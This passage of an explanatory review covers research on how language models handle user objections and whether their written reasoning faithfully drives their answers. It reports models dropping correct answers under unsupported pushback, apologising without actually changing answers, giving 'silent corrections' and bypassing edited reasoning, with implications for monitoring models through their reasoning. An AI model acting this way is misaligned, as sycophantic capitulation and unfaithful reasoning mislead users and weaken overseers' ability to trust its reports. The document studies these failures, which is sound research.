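On two other question sets, 70% to 91% of the corrected answers from the Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B repeated the user's words exactly. But copying did not explain all the corrections. When the user gave a less common name for the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B still got 77% of the persistent errors right, and only about half of those replies used the name the user gave.

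Real evidence affected the models much as a user's assertion did. Tran used a keyword search to find a sentence in the documents that accompany each question and passed it to the model as a retrieved note. Across four models, the top-ranked sentence repaired 90 of 111 persistent errors when it contained the answer and 20 of 330 when it didn't. On questions that the models had answered correctly, sentences without the answer cut accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

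A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether an objection has persuaded it. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence, stated on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.10 when the user agreed with it and by 0.15 when the user gave the correct answer. Other models did not show this pattern.

These results cover only short factual answers in English, from models with at most 32 billion parameters. The repair attempts never prompted the models to reason, and Tran does not claim that reconsidering step by step would also fail. The scoring also counted any reply that contained the correct answer as correct, even if the reply rejected that answer. When another model read and scored the full replies, Mistral-7B's repair rate after being plainly told the answer fell from 72% to 55%.

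### Is adopting a supplied answer a genuine revision?

When the user only stated an answer, Qwen2.5-7B switched to a correct one in 57 of 81 cases (70%) and abandoned its own correct answer after the user stated a false one in 77 of 119 (65%). The user's statement clearly influenced the model's answer, but whether the user was right made little difference. One would expect a model to resist far more on questions it had answered correctly, so these changes were not genuine revision.

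Giving way can be reasonable on a trivia question. There is little to recompute, and a person who misremembers a date can often only take someone else's word for it. If users are usually right when they volunteer an answer, accepting it is a sensible policy, but the model's agreement then adds no support to what the user already believed.

A better test of an objection to the model's reasoning is to give the model the reason for the objection but not the conclusion. If a student says her grade should be 10, the model can just copy the number. If she instead points out the counter-argument in her third paragraph, the model has to work out for itself that the grade should be 10.

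In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model attempted a problem, and a second model, which could see the correct answer and often a full solution, explained what had gone wrong. A filter masked the answer in this feedback. The first model then tried again, up to ten times. The study tested three models from Meta's Llama family and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking.

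Detailed feedback helped a good deal. Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3% accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, 26.7 percentage points higher than when told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback it received, and on the competition problems even the best models fell 15% to 25% short. A judge model attributed 63% to 100% of Claude's remaining errors, depending on the dataset, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

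So models can give up right answers too easily and still fail to use good feedback on wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause of this failure in the models' confidence and in how familiar the subject was, but found none. Models probably fail to use some feedback because they can't carry out the step it describes, even when the description is correct.

### Would the model have fixed the error anyway?

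A model that corrects its answer after a user objects might have made the same correction without the objection. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Models then revised the flawed answers, once with simulated user feedback and once with only a request to improve them.

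| Reviser | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 77.9% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 89% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 53% | 26% |

The feedback clearly helped, especially with the smaller model. But Gemini would have fixed most of the planted errors without it, so a user who complained and got a good correction would usually be wrong to credit the complaint. The figures for real conversations are less reliable, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the judge model on whether a revision had addressed the user's complaint.

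The two studies tested different kinds of errors, which may explain why these success rates are so much higher than Tran's, where asking again corrected almost nothing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into text written by another model, and the models revising it might never have made those errors themselves. In Tran's study the model had made the errors itself, and whatever caused its wrong answer was still present when it was asked again.

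A revision that fails to fix the problem can also read better than one that does. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, and asked a stronger Gemini model to compare the two revisions. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the stronger model preferred the one that fixed the problem in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and in only 34% of cases from real conversations. A user comparing an old answer with a new one could easily make the same mistake.

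### Arguing with a model and asking it to judge

A dispute can reach a model as a user's reply to its answer, or as two arguments side by side for it to compare. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared these formats on multiple-choice questions, using eight models from 2024 and 2025. Each model first answered with its reasoning. The opposing argument came from a different model that had reached another answer to the same question, so it was a real line of thought and not a deliberate attempt to mislead. When the first answer was wrong, the opposing one was always right. The table gives averages over the eight models:

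| How the model met the opposing answer | Adopted it when its own was wrong | Adopted it when its own was right |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 55.7% | 31.1% |
| User's reply with the full argument | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| User's reply with half of the argument cut | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| User's reply with the answer only, asking the model to assess it | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% |
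| Casual remark on where the two arguments diverge | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% |

Longer arguments persuaded more often, whether they were right or wrong. The models also responded to quality. When another model scored a sample of the arguments on a 25-point scale, user arguments that had succeeded averaged 0.89 points higher than the original, and those that had failed averaged 2.58 points lower.

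The flat assertion in the last row produced the most corrections but was among the least discriminating. About half of the first answers in this experiment were wrong, and about 55% of the switches after "The answer should be C" were correct. If the model were instead right 80% of the time and users contested right and wrong answers alike, the same adoption rates would make only about 23% of its switches correct, or 31% with the side-by-side format, so a change of answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

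Kim and Khashabi conclude that a casual and assertive style can persuade a model more than reasoning does. But their comparison doesn't isolate style, because the formal messages also asked the model to assess the opposing answer and consider its own earlier analysis, while the flat assertion asked for nothing. The request to assess may matter at least as much as the tone. In the conversation logs, the models seldom apologised, and instead bent or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer, which is regeneration rather than genuine revision.

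Kim and Khashabi recommend that anyone who wants an error corrected present the dispute to the model as an evaluation in a new session. That format had the largest gap between warranted and unwarranted switches, 24.6 points compared with 17.1 for the flat assertion. Contrary to the general pattern, GPT-4o mini adopted the opposing answer more often as a judge than in conversation.

### Apologies and other signs of giving way

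The tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether the answer has changed. Alnasser and colleagues studied this in 14 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history, some asking for facts, some for explanations and some for advice. After each answer, a simulated user made one of six kinds of challenge:

- **Factual correction:** "That's completely false."
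- **Evidence:** "That's baseless."
- **Competence:** "Your reasoning is flawed."
- **Established knowledge:** "That contradicts standard interpretations."
- **Role:** "You're not qualified to advise on this."
- **Accountability:** "That advice could cause real harm."

None of these objections gives a reason specific to the answer, and the researchers raised them whether or not the answer was right. A judge model then classified the 32,340 replies. In 85%, the model validated the user, for example by apologising or praising the objection. Yet 65% kept the original claim, 18% softened it, 15% dropped it and only 1.5% replaced it with another.

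About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. Replies without an apology kept it 68% of the time, so an apology is only weak evidence that the model has changed its answer. Strongly worded objections drew apologies 42% of the time, compared with 23% for mild ones. A user who takes "you're right, I apologise" as a correction may then rely on the answer they contested.

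The kind of challenge had a modest effect that depended on the task. When users questioned the evidence for advice, models kept the advice 9.4 percentage points more often than the average for advice tasks. When users questioned the model's right to give advice, models kept it 6.7 points less often. They also referred users elsewhere, particularly to a doctor, in 57% of replies about health advice. These referrals may be sensible, but they don't answer the objection.

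How often a claim was dropped varied far more between models than between kinds of challenge. GPT-5.2, which had also helped to write the questions, dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in about 40%. Larger and more capable models were not consistently firmer. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that dropped one was nearly always giving way without good reason. Advice and explanations can't be checked this way. Human annotators often disagreed about whether a model had softened a claim or kept it, so the 18% figure is less certain than the broader split between keeping and dropping.

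### Is sycophancy a failure of updating?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it goes along with what a user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy. The common explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and people rate agreement highly. Shapira and colleagues argue that this explanation focuses too much on the user. In their view, models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in the conversation, which is usually useful, and they are sycophantic when they give a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves.

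Researchers tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all released in 2026, on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a sentence to each question endorsing a plausible wrong option, and varied its stated source. The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt credited it with a better track record.

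Under Bayes' rule, how much weight a model should give an objection depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a model gives its answer to a ten-option question an 80% probability and spreads the rest evenly, so the odds favor its answer over any particular rival by 36 to 1. A source then names one of the rivals. If the source is right 90% of the time and its errors are also spread evenly, it is 81 times as likely to name that rival when the rival is correct as when the model's answer is correct. The odds become 36 to 81, so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the ratio is 9 and the model should keep its answer. Switching to the first source's answer would be reasonable even if it turned out to be wrong, but switching because a user objects without support usually would not be.

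Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models answered differently depending on who would read the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, so the models were probably not tailoring their answers to please a reader in the moment. Training on approval may still have left them with a habit of agreeing, regardless of who is reading. The instructions in both cases also said that only correctness counted, which may have reduced any attempt to please. However, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

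Models that give way less to users also accept fewer suggestions from trustworthy sources. In a further comparison, half of the suggestions were correct and addressed questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from a user who offered no evidence 21% of the time and from a trustworthy source 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it is less likely to adopt suggestions in general and not noticeably better at distinguishing the two sources, since both models followed the trustworthy source only about 1.3 times as often as the user.

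System prompts that warned models against deferring to the user had a similar side effect: they also reduced the influence of reliable sources, probably because the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy and preserved general abilities, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct information from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of following such sources, they found about a third of the same weights. Repeating the original search with new examples recovered 70% to 85%, so the overlap is substantial but partial. Shapira and colleagues expect that separating the two behaviours will require targeted training.

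These are the newest models in any of the experiments here, but the prompts allowed them to return only an option letter. The results therefore don't show how they would respond to a detailed objection if they were free to argue back.

### Wording an objection and checking the reply

For most purposes, the best objection identifies a specific error, gives evidence the model can check, such as a quoted passage, and asks the model to assess the point. "Are you sure?" and "that's wrong" mostly test how easily a model gives way. A user who already knows the correct answer can get the model to adopt it by stating it, but then learns nothing from the model's agreement. Leaving the answer out, at least at first, lets the user see whether the model can reach it from the evidence. Telling the model to hold its position is risky because it may then resist good corrections too.

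Naming a source probably makes an objection more effective, even when the objection is false. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a user's report that a tool had returned an answer swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did. Pasting in the source is safer than only citing it.

A control objection shows what the model would have done without a good reason. Suppose a user pastes in a contract and a letter and asks for the deadline to reply. The contract allows 30 calendar days from delivery. The letter is dated 15 May and its delivery stamp reads 18 May. The model counts from 15 May and answers 14 June. The user can try each of these messages in a separate chat, starting from the same first answer:

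| Message | What a model that checks should do |
|---|---|
| "The contract counts from delivery, not from the date on the letter." | Find the stamp and move to 17 June |
| "The contract counts working days, not calendar days." | Reject this, since the contract says calendar days |
| "I don't think that's right." | Keep its answer unless it finds an error |
| "Please check your answer and improve it." | Keep its answer unless it finds an error |

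The second message is false but just as confident as the first. If the model accepts it and moves the deadline to late June, its acceptance of the first message is poor evidence that it read the contract. If the third or fourth message also produces 17 June, the model could find the error without the specific objection, which may have made no difference. The user should compare the date and the calculation behind it in each reply, regardless of whether the model says the user is right.

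Trying a true objection and a false one once each can expose a model that accepts anything, but a single refusal of the false objection proves little. If a model accepted the true objection in nine of ten runs and the false one in three of ten, it would be three times as likely to accept a true objection as a false one. By the arithmetic at the start, a user who put the odds at 4 to 1 against their own objection should still think it slightly more likely to be wrong than right after this model accepts it.

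## If the written reasoning is edited, does the answer follow?

A user who objects in a chat has to wait and see what the model does with the objection. An experimenter who can write part of the model's output can change the disputed step directly. Suppose a model adds 111 and 435 by writing that 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. The basic experiment goes like this:

1. Save the model's reasoning and its answer, 546.
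2. Change one step, for example 511 to 611, and work out the answer that the change implies, which is 646.
3. Delete everything after the changed step.
4. Give the model the question and the edited reasoning, as if it had written that reasoning itself, and let it continue.

If the model answers 646, its answer depended on the changed step. If it answers 546, either the answer didn't depend on that step or the model corrected the error. Any other number suggests the edit only disrupted its work. Extra runs from the unedited reasoning show how often the answer changes without an edit.

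Most of the evidence comes from models with public weights. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) explains that closed models often have safeguards, such as signature checks, that make their reasoning hard to edit. When the researchers put the altered reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

### Early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four kinds of edit to the written reasoning of a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. First they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gives the same answer as it does with the full reasoning, the remaining sentences probably made no difference. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science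 questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

Next, they had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, deleted everything after it and let the first model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two and chosen 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The reasoning followed the edit, but the final choice is odd, since 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%. The study would have counted this as a changed answer, because it measured only whether answers changed, not whether they changed to what the edit implied.

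The other two edits tested whether something besides the meaning of the text was helping the model. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the exact wording probably did not carry useful hidden information. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering immediately, so the extra computation that comes with a longer text did not explain the benefit of reasoning, at least for this model.

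Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models relied less on the written steps, and models of any given size relied less on them when the sums were easier. These models are obsolete, but the same pattern appears in newer ones.

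### Editing a checklist that determines the answer

It is often unclear what an edit to free-form reasoning implies. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into an answer. There were four:

- **Chemistry grading.** The model marks six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. The edit flips an item.
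- **Fact-checking.** The model answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim, which determine whether the verdict is "supported" or "refuted". The edit flips answers.
- **Checking claims against a table.** The model writes a formal query, and the result of running it is the answer. The edit changes a column or an operator.
- **Predicting what a program returns.** The model writes out the value of each variable line by line. The edit changes one value.

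The researchers tested twelve open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode and all randomness. After a model filled in its structure and answered, they gave it the same question with an edited structure and had it complete that structure with a final answer.

The researchers replaced the structure the model wrote with the correct one if it was wrong (a correction), and introduced an error that implied a different answer if it was right (a counterfactual edit). In one example, Qwen3-8B marked seven of eight chemistry items as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false, and the model's new grade was 6, which matched the edited list.

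Let *m* be the structure that the model filled in, *y* its answer, *m*\* the edited structure and *y*\* the answer after the edit. *C* is the fixed rule, so *C*(*m*) is the answer that a structure implies. Over *N* cases, the two main measures are:

F_ID = (number of cases where *C*(*m*) = *y*) ÷ *N*

F_Strong = (number of cases where *C*(*m*) = *y* and *C*(*m*\*) = *y*\*) ÷ *N*

F_ID measures how often a model's answer agrees with its own structure. F_Strong also requires the new answer to agree with the edited structure. Suppose a model grades ten chemistry answers, and eight of the grades match its own checklists. After the checklists are edited, five of those eight grades match the new versions. F_ID is then 0.8 and F_Strong is 0.5. The gap of 0.3 comes from the three grades that had seemed to come from the checklists but either stayed the same after the edits or changed to the wrong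 number.

A case that fails the first condition can't count towards F_Strong, whatever happens later. In another example, Qwen3-8B marked four items as true but gave a grade of 6. Given a corrected checklist with two true items, it gave a 2. Somov and colleagues rightly present this as a successful correction, but it would not count towards F_Strong because the original grade of 6 didn't match the four items marked true.

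The results for four of the larger models show how much the gap depends on the task. Each cell gives F_ID followed by F_Strong:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.70 |
| Fact-checking | 0.72 → 0.31 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.81 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.10 |
| Table claims | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.66 → 0.56 |
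| Program output | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.24 | 0.60 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.16 |

Somov and colleagues report average gaps of about 18 to 23 percentage points on chemistry, fact-checking and program output, though averaging all twelve models in their results gives 18 to 24. The gap for table claims was only about 7 points, partly because the models' answers often disagreed with their own queries even before any edits. A small gap is a good sign only if F_ID is high. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, had a gap of zero on this task because it scored zero on both measures.

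The model's answer generally followed corrections less often than it followed edits that introduced errors, though the difference was smallest in fact-checking. This is discouraging for anyone contesting an answer, because a valid objection is a correction. But the researchers could only correct structures that the model had got wrong, and those questions were probably harder for it. The difference may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the type of edit.

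### Making the answer follow the edit

Somov and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to tell the model that someone might have altered the structure and that it should trust the structure over the original question. The strongest version told the model to do so even against common sense. The effects varied widely by task and model. Qwen3-8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.63 in chemistry but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact-checking. The strongest instructions raised Qwen3-32B's fact-checking score from 0.50 to 0.76 but lowered Qwen3-235B's from 0.10 to 0.01.

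The second remedy was to have the model fill in the structure as before, then pass it to a small program that applied the rule and returned the answer. Across the eight models tested this way, the gap mostly fell below 3 percentage points. The exceptions included two small models in chemistry, Gemma-2-2B (26 points) and Falcon-3-3B (18 points), which had trouble writing a correct request to the program. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting gaps don't match the main results. For example, the starting gap for Qwen3-8B in fact-checking is 63 points in this comparison but 41 in the main results.

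With the tool, average accuracy stayed about the same in chemistry but fell from 0.59 to 0.50 in fact-checking, from 0.49 to 0.28 on table claims and from 0.40 to 0.30 on program output. If the structure is wrong, a tool that applies it strictly will return a wrong answer, even when the model could have reached the right one from the question.

The third remedy was preference training, which adjusts a model to favour one kind of reply over another. In each training pair, the preferred reply followed the edited structure and the other kept the original answer. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.52 to 0.73 in chemistry and from 0.30 to 0.37 on program output. In fact-checking, it became more accurate (0.63 to 0.92) and more consistent with its own checklists (F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93), but no more responsive to changes in them (F_Strong slipped from 0.31 to 0.29).

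### Could the models not do the calculation, or did they avoid it?

Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is "largely computational". If so, the models follow an edited structure but struggle to work out the answer it implies, which is why the tool helps so much. Alternatively, they may be able to do the calculation but answer from the original question instead of the edited structure.

If calculation were the main problem, the models best at it should follow the edits most often. This holds in chemistry, where the smallest models find it hard to count true items, and the share of grades that matched the edited checklist rose from 26% for Qwen3-1.7B to 86% for Qwen3-32B.

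The program task shows the opposite. Of all the models, Qwen3-235B predicted the correct output most often (71% of the time) but followed the edited trace least often (17%). In one example from the paper, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace gives an intermediate value of 4, and the function returns 8. The edit changes the 4 to a 7, so the edited trace implies 14. A model that can run whole functions can surely double 7, so if it still answers 8, it has probably worked from the program and ignored the trace. Somov and colleagues also attribute the failures on this task to "active bypass rather than computational inability", which is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion.

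The tool spares the model the calculation and also prevents it from answering directly from the question, so the gap would shrink whether the model had been miscalculating or bypassing the edited structure. Showing the model the edited structure without the original question could separate these explanations. A model that can't do the calculation will still fail, while one that had been bypassing the structure should now succeed. The wrong answers could also help separate them, since a model that miscalculates should produce various wrong numbers, while one that ignores the edit should keep returning its original answer.

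The computational explanation therefore fits chemistry grading fairly well and program output badly. Fact-checking is probably a mixture, since the models judged an average of 82% of the claims correctly without any checklist and so had another way to reach a verdict. The difference matters to a teacher who corrects a rubric item. If the model can't add up the scores, a calculator would help, but if it has already settled on a grade from reading the essay, it may keep that grade regardless of the rubric.

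### Editing free-form reasoning

*RFEval* tests free-form reasoning on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and reviews of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues placed this argument at the start of a reasoning model's chain of thought, let the model continue and compared the result with its normal output. They tested twelve open models and left out cases where the flawed argument agreed with the model's own reasoning.

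They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

- Its normal reasoning and answer agree with each other.
- Its reasoning and answer also agree after the insertion, or it identifies the flaw that made it change direction.
- The insertion changes the conclusion of its reasoning, its answer or both.

By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B did best, with 73.3% of its results faithful, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was among the worst, with 27.5%. The most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion. Some models reasoned towards the wrong answer and then gave a different one without explanation, which the researchers call a silent correction.

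Faithfulness varied with the type of problem, averaging 24% for code, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has to fix a mathematical error for the solution to work, whereas a legal question allows several defensible arguments. Faithfulness also varied with training. In two model families, versions trained only on worked examples scored about 60%. Adding reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers lowered this to 46% in one family and 51% in the other. Rewarding correct final answers does not penalise a silent correction, because the final answer is still right.

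The third condition can penalize a model for correcting an error. Suppose a model normally answers 12, and the inserted argument points to 15. The model writes that the argument dropped a factor, redoes the step and answers 12. An auditor would want this response, but *RFEval* counts it as unfaithful because neither the conclusion nor the answer has changed. Inconsistency was the more common reason for failure, so such cases don't explain most of the 49.7%, but a low score can partly reflect careful checking.

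Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, treats unchanged answers even more severely. He had a GPT-4o-based agent write its reasoning, reversed the logic of the first step and let the agent continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged how similar the old and new answers were. Khanzadeh counted a nearly unchanged answer as a violation. He reports violation rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent still gave essentially its original answer.

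These numbers are weak evidence. The paper describes 500 queries but bases its overall rate of 77% on 30 reasoning traces. The rates for the three subjects can't all come from those 30, since a rate of 96% needs at least 23 traces and one of 92% needs at least 12 more. Khanzadeh says the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its original answer. He considers this "catastrophic" for faithfulness, but an agent that rejects a false statement about the climate is doing what most users would want.

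*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh) found that written reasoning matters most in mathematics, while *RFEval* (Han and colleagues) found mathematics to be one of the subjects where reasoning is least faithful. Both can be right because they used different tests. *Project Ariadne* measured only whether the answer changed after the reasoning was edited, while *RFEval* also required the reasoning and the answer to agree afterwards. The models also differed, and GPT-4o may have needed its written steps for calculations that newer reasoning models can redo from scratch.

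### Changing a premise and leaving the conclusion

What happens to the text after the edited step also matters. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to tidy a set of files by archiving every unlocked log file and never touching a locked one. Each model reasoned separately about pairs of situations that were identical except that one file was locked in the first and unlocked in the second.

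With their own reasoning, the models never moved the locked file. The researchers then gave them the reasoning written for the unlocked version, while the prompt still said that the file was locked. Following this reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45). Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104 pairs, exactly as often as when the file was unlocked.

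When the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock in a finished chain of thought, the action changed in just one pair. The models' answers about whether the file was locked did shift, so the edit did affect them. But the reasoning still ended with the old decision, and the models apparently followed that. Replacing the whole text changed the decision too.

So a person who corrects a premise in a model's reasoning should delete the conclusions that rest on it and have the model write them again. Even a correct premise right before the decision may not be enough. In a related test, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule when it acted without reasoning. An accurate table of which files were locked reduced this to 32%, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. A row of dots of the same length left it at 47%. The model needed to work out what the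 facts meant for its next command.

A model can also keep acting on old conclusions after receiving new information. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B's earlier notes correctly described a file as unlocked, and the model then received a message that someone had switched the lock. When it had to act at once, it moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with the notes and in 10 without them. When it could reason first, with the notes still in place, it moved the file in 21 cases. An objection late in a conversation may face the same problem, because the transcript still contains the model's earlier conclusions. Letting the model reason afresh after the objection will probably help, though it is no guarantee.

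### What a model does with a step it didn't write

When an edit to the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, people usually conclude that the reasoning was for show. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens after an edit in *Schrödinger’s CoT*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, add three-digit numbers step by step, and changed one digit in its working. On average, the next number reflected the edit only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the total into its final answer, it gave the altered total about half the time and the original total otherwise.

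The researchers then let the model continue freely and sorted 60 of the results by hand:

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and fixed it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added a strange extra step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% |

In the third group, one chain of thought for 252 + 175 was edited to add 500 where the model would have added 100. The model then subtracted 325 to compensate and reached the correct 427, which looks like working backwards from a known answer. The first group is harder to interpret, because the model may have checked the sum and found it wrong, or it may have already had the right answer and noticed that the working no longer led to it. Another model sorted all 3,072 continuations and put 66.6% in the first group and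 11.7% in the second.

The first of three problems with text edits is that the model may detect the change and repair it. The repair can be a sign of careful reasoning, so the experimenter has to read the reasoning that follows the edit as well as the answer.

A second problem is that the model still has the question after its reasoning is edited, so it can work out the answer again, as the stronger models probably did with the program traces. The edited step may have contributed to the model's first answer, even though the model could reach the answer without it the second time.

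The third problem is that the edited text may be something the model would never have written. A model that adds well rarely makes a sudden arithmetic error, so inserting one may change how it processes the whole passage. Kang and colleagues found evidence of this in the model's attention, which controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. At one step of the sum, the model followed the edit 21.1% of the time. When the researchers forced it to use attention patterns from unedited sums, it followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With patterns from other edited sums, the rate was 14.7%, so forcing a pattern did not by itself cause the increase.

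The model therefore seems to rely on that step much more in normal use than the text edit suggested. The edit made the step look suspicious, and the model relied on it less. This is one reason to compare text edits with interventions on the activations, which can change a value after the model has read the text. The finding comes from one model and from sums it may be able to do without reasoning, but it shows that a model can use its written steps more than an unchanged answer suggests.

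### When the answer should stay the same

Many of these experiments introduce errors, and a model that rejects an error is often right to do so. If someone changes 511 to 611, the sum of 111 and 435 is still 546. In the program example, the function returns 8, so 14 is "correct" only if the model's job is to follow the trace. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered the reasoning of six open models and checked whether the final answers followed it. They acknowledge that an answer that departs from the reasoning is not always a failure. They were more interested in consistent behaviour than in correct answers because they wanted people to be able to monitor and control a model through its reasoning.

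What an unchanged answer means depends on whether the edit is true:

| | The answer follows the edit | The answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The edit fixes an error** | The correction worked | The model failed to revise, unless the error didn't affect the answer |
| **The edit introduces an error** | The answer depended on the step, and the model didn't catch the error | The model caught the error, solved the problem another way or never used the step |

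The top row matters most to someone contesting an answer. When a correction is true and should change the answer, accuracy and faithfulness both require a new answer, so a failure to revise is hard to justify. False edits are still useful as a control, as false objections are in a chat.

The two goals can conflict when developers train on such tests. In the preference training by Somov and colleagues, the preferred replies follow the edited structure even when the edit is wrong. That makes sense in a system where a qualified person has the final say over the checklist, but in a chat with strangers it would make the model easier to mislead. Anyone who uses these scores first has to decide whether the model should treat the edited text as an instruction or as a claim to check.

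### Letting the model write the alternative

Resampling avoids text that the model would never have written. The experimenter cuts the reasoning just before a step and lets the model continue from there many times, with the usual randomness. Some continuations will include the same point and others will not. If the answers differ between the two groups, the step probably influenced the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) uses resampling to measure the influence of individual steps.

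Suppose a model's reasoning about a loan includes the sentence "the applicant changed jobs twice last year", and the model refuses the loan. An auditor cuts the reasoning off just before that sentence and has the model continue from there 100 times. The model mentions the job changes at that point in 60 of the continuations and refuses the loan in 45 of those (75%). In the other 40, it writes something else at that point and refuses the loan in 28 (70%). The sentence made little difference, so the applicant would gain little by contesting it. If the model had refused in only 10 of the 40 (25%), the sentence would be well worth contesting.

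A point removed from one sentence can also come back a few sentences later. In that case, the 70% might only show that the model got to the job changes by another route. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated resampling to measure a sentence's resilience. In the loan example, the auditor would cut the text each time the job changes reappeared and have the model continue from there. If the point keeps returning, deleting it once from the written reasoning is a poor test of whether it matters.

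Resampling needs many runs for every step, and someone has to decide which continuations make the same point. It also can't test an alternative that the model never produces. A teacher who wants to know whether the counter-argument item affects the grade can hold the earlier items fixed, have the model continue from there many times, and compare the grades from runs that give credit for the item with those from runs that don't. But if the model never gives credit, she has nothing to compare, so she has to enter the correction herself and accept that the model may treat it differently from text it wrote.

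## What can interventions on a model's activations show that text cannot?

A model can read an edit to its written reasoning, so it may detect and correct the change. Activation patching leaves the text unchanged: an experimenter runs the model on two slightly different inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and observes the effect on the answer.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has its own list of activations (2,048 numbers in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B). Later tokens draw on these lists through attention. When a model writes "Step 1: Mosk", the name can influence the rest of the text only through the activations at its tokens. The experimenter replaces these activations.

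### Swapping one step of a lookup

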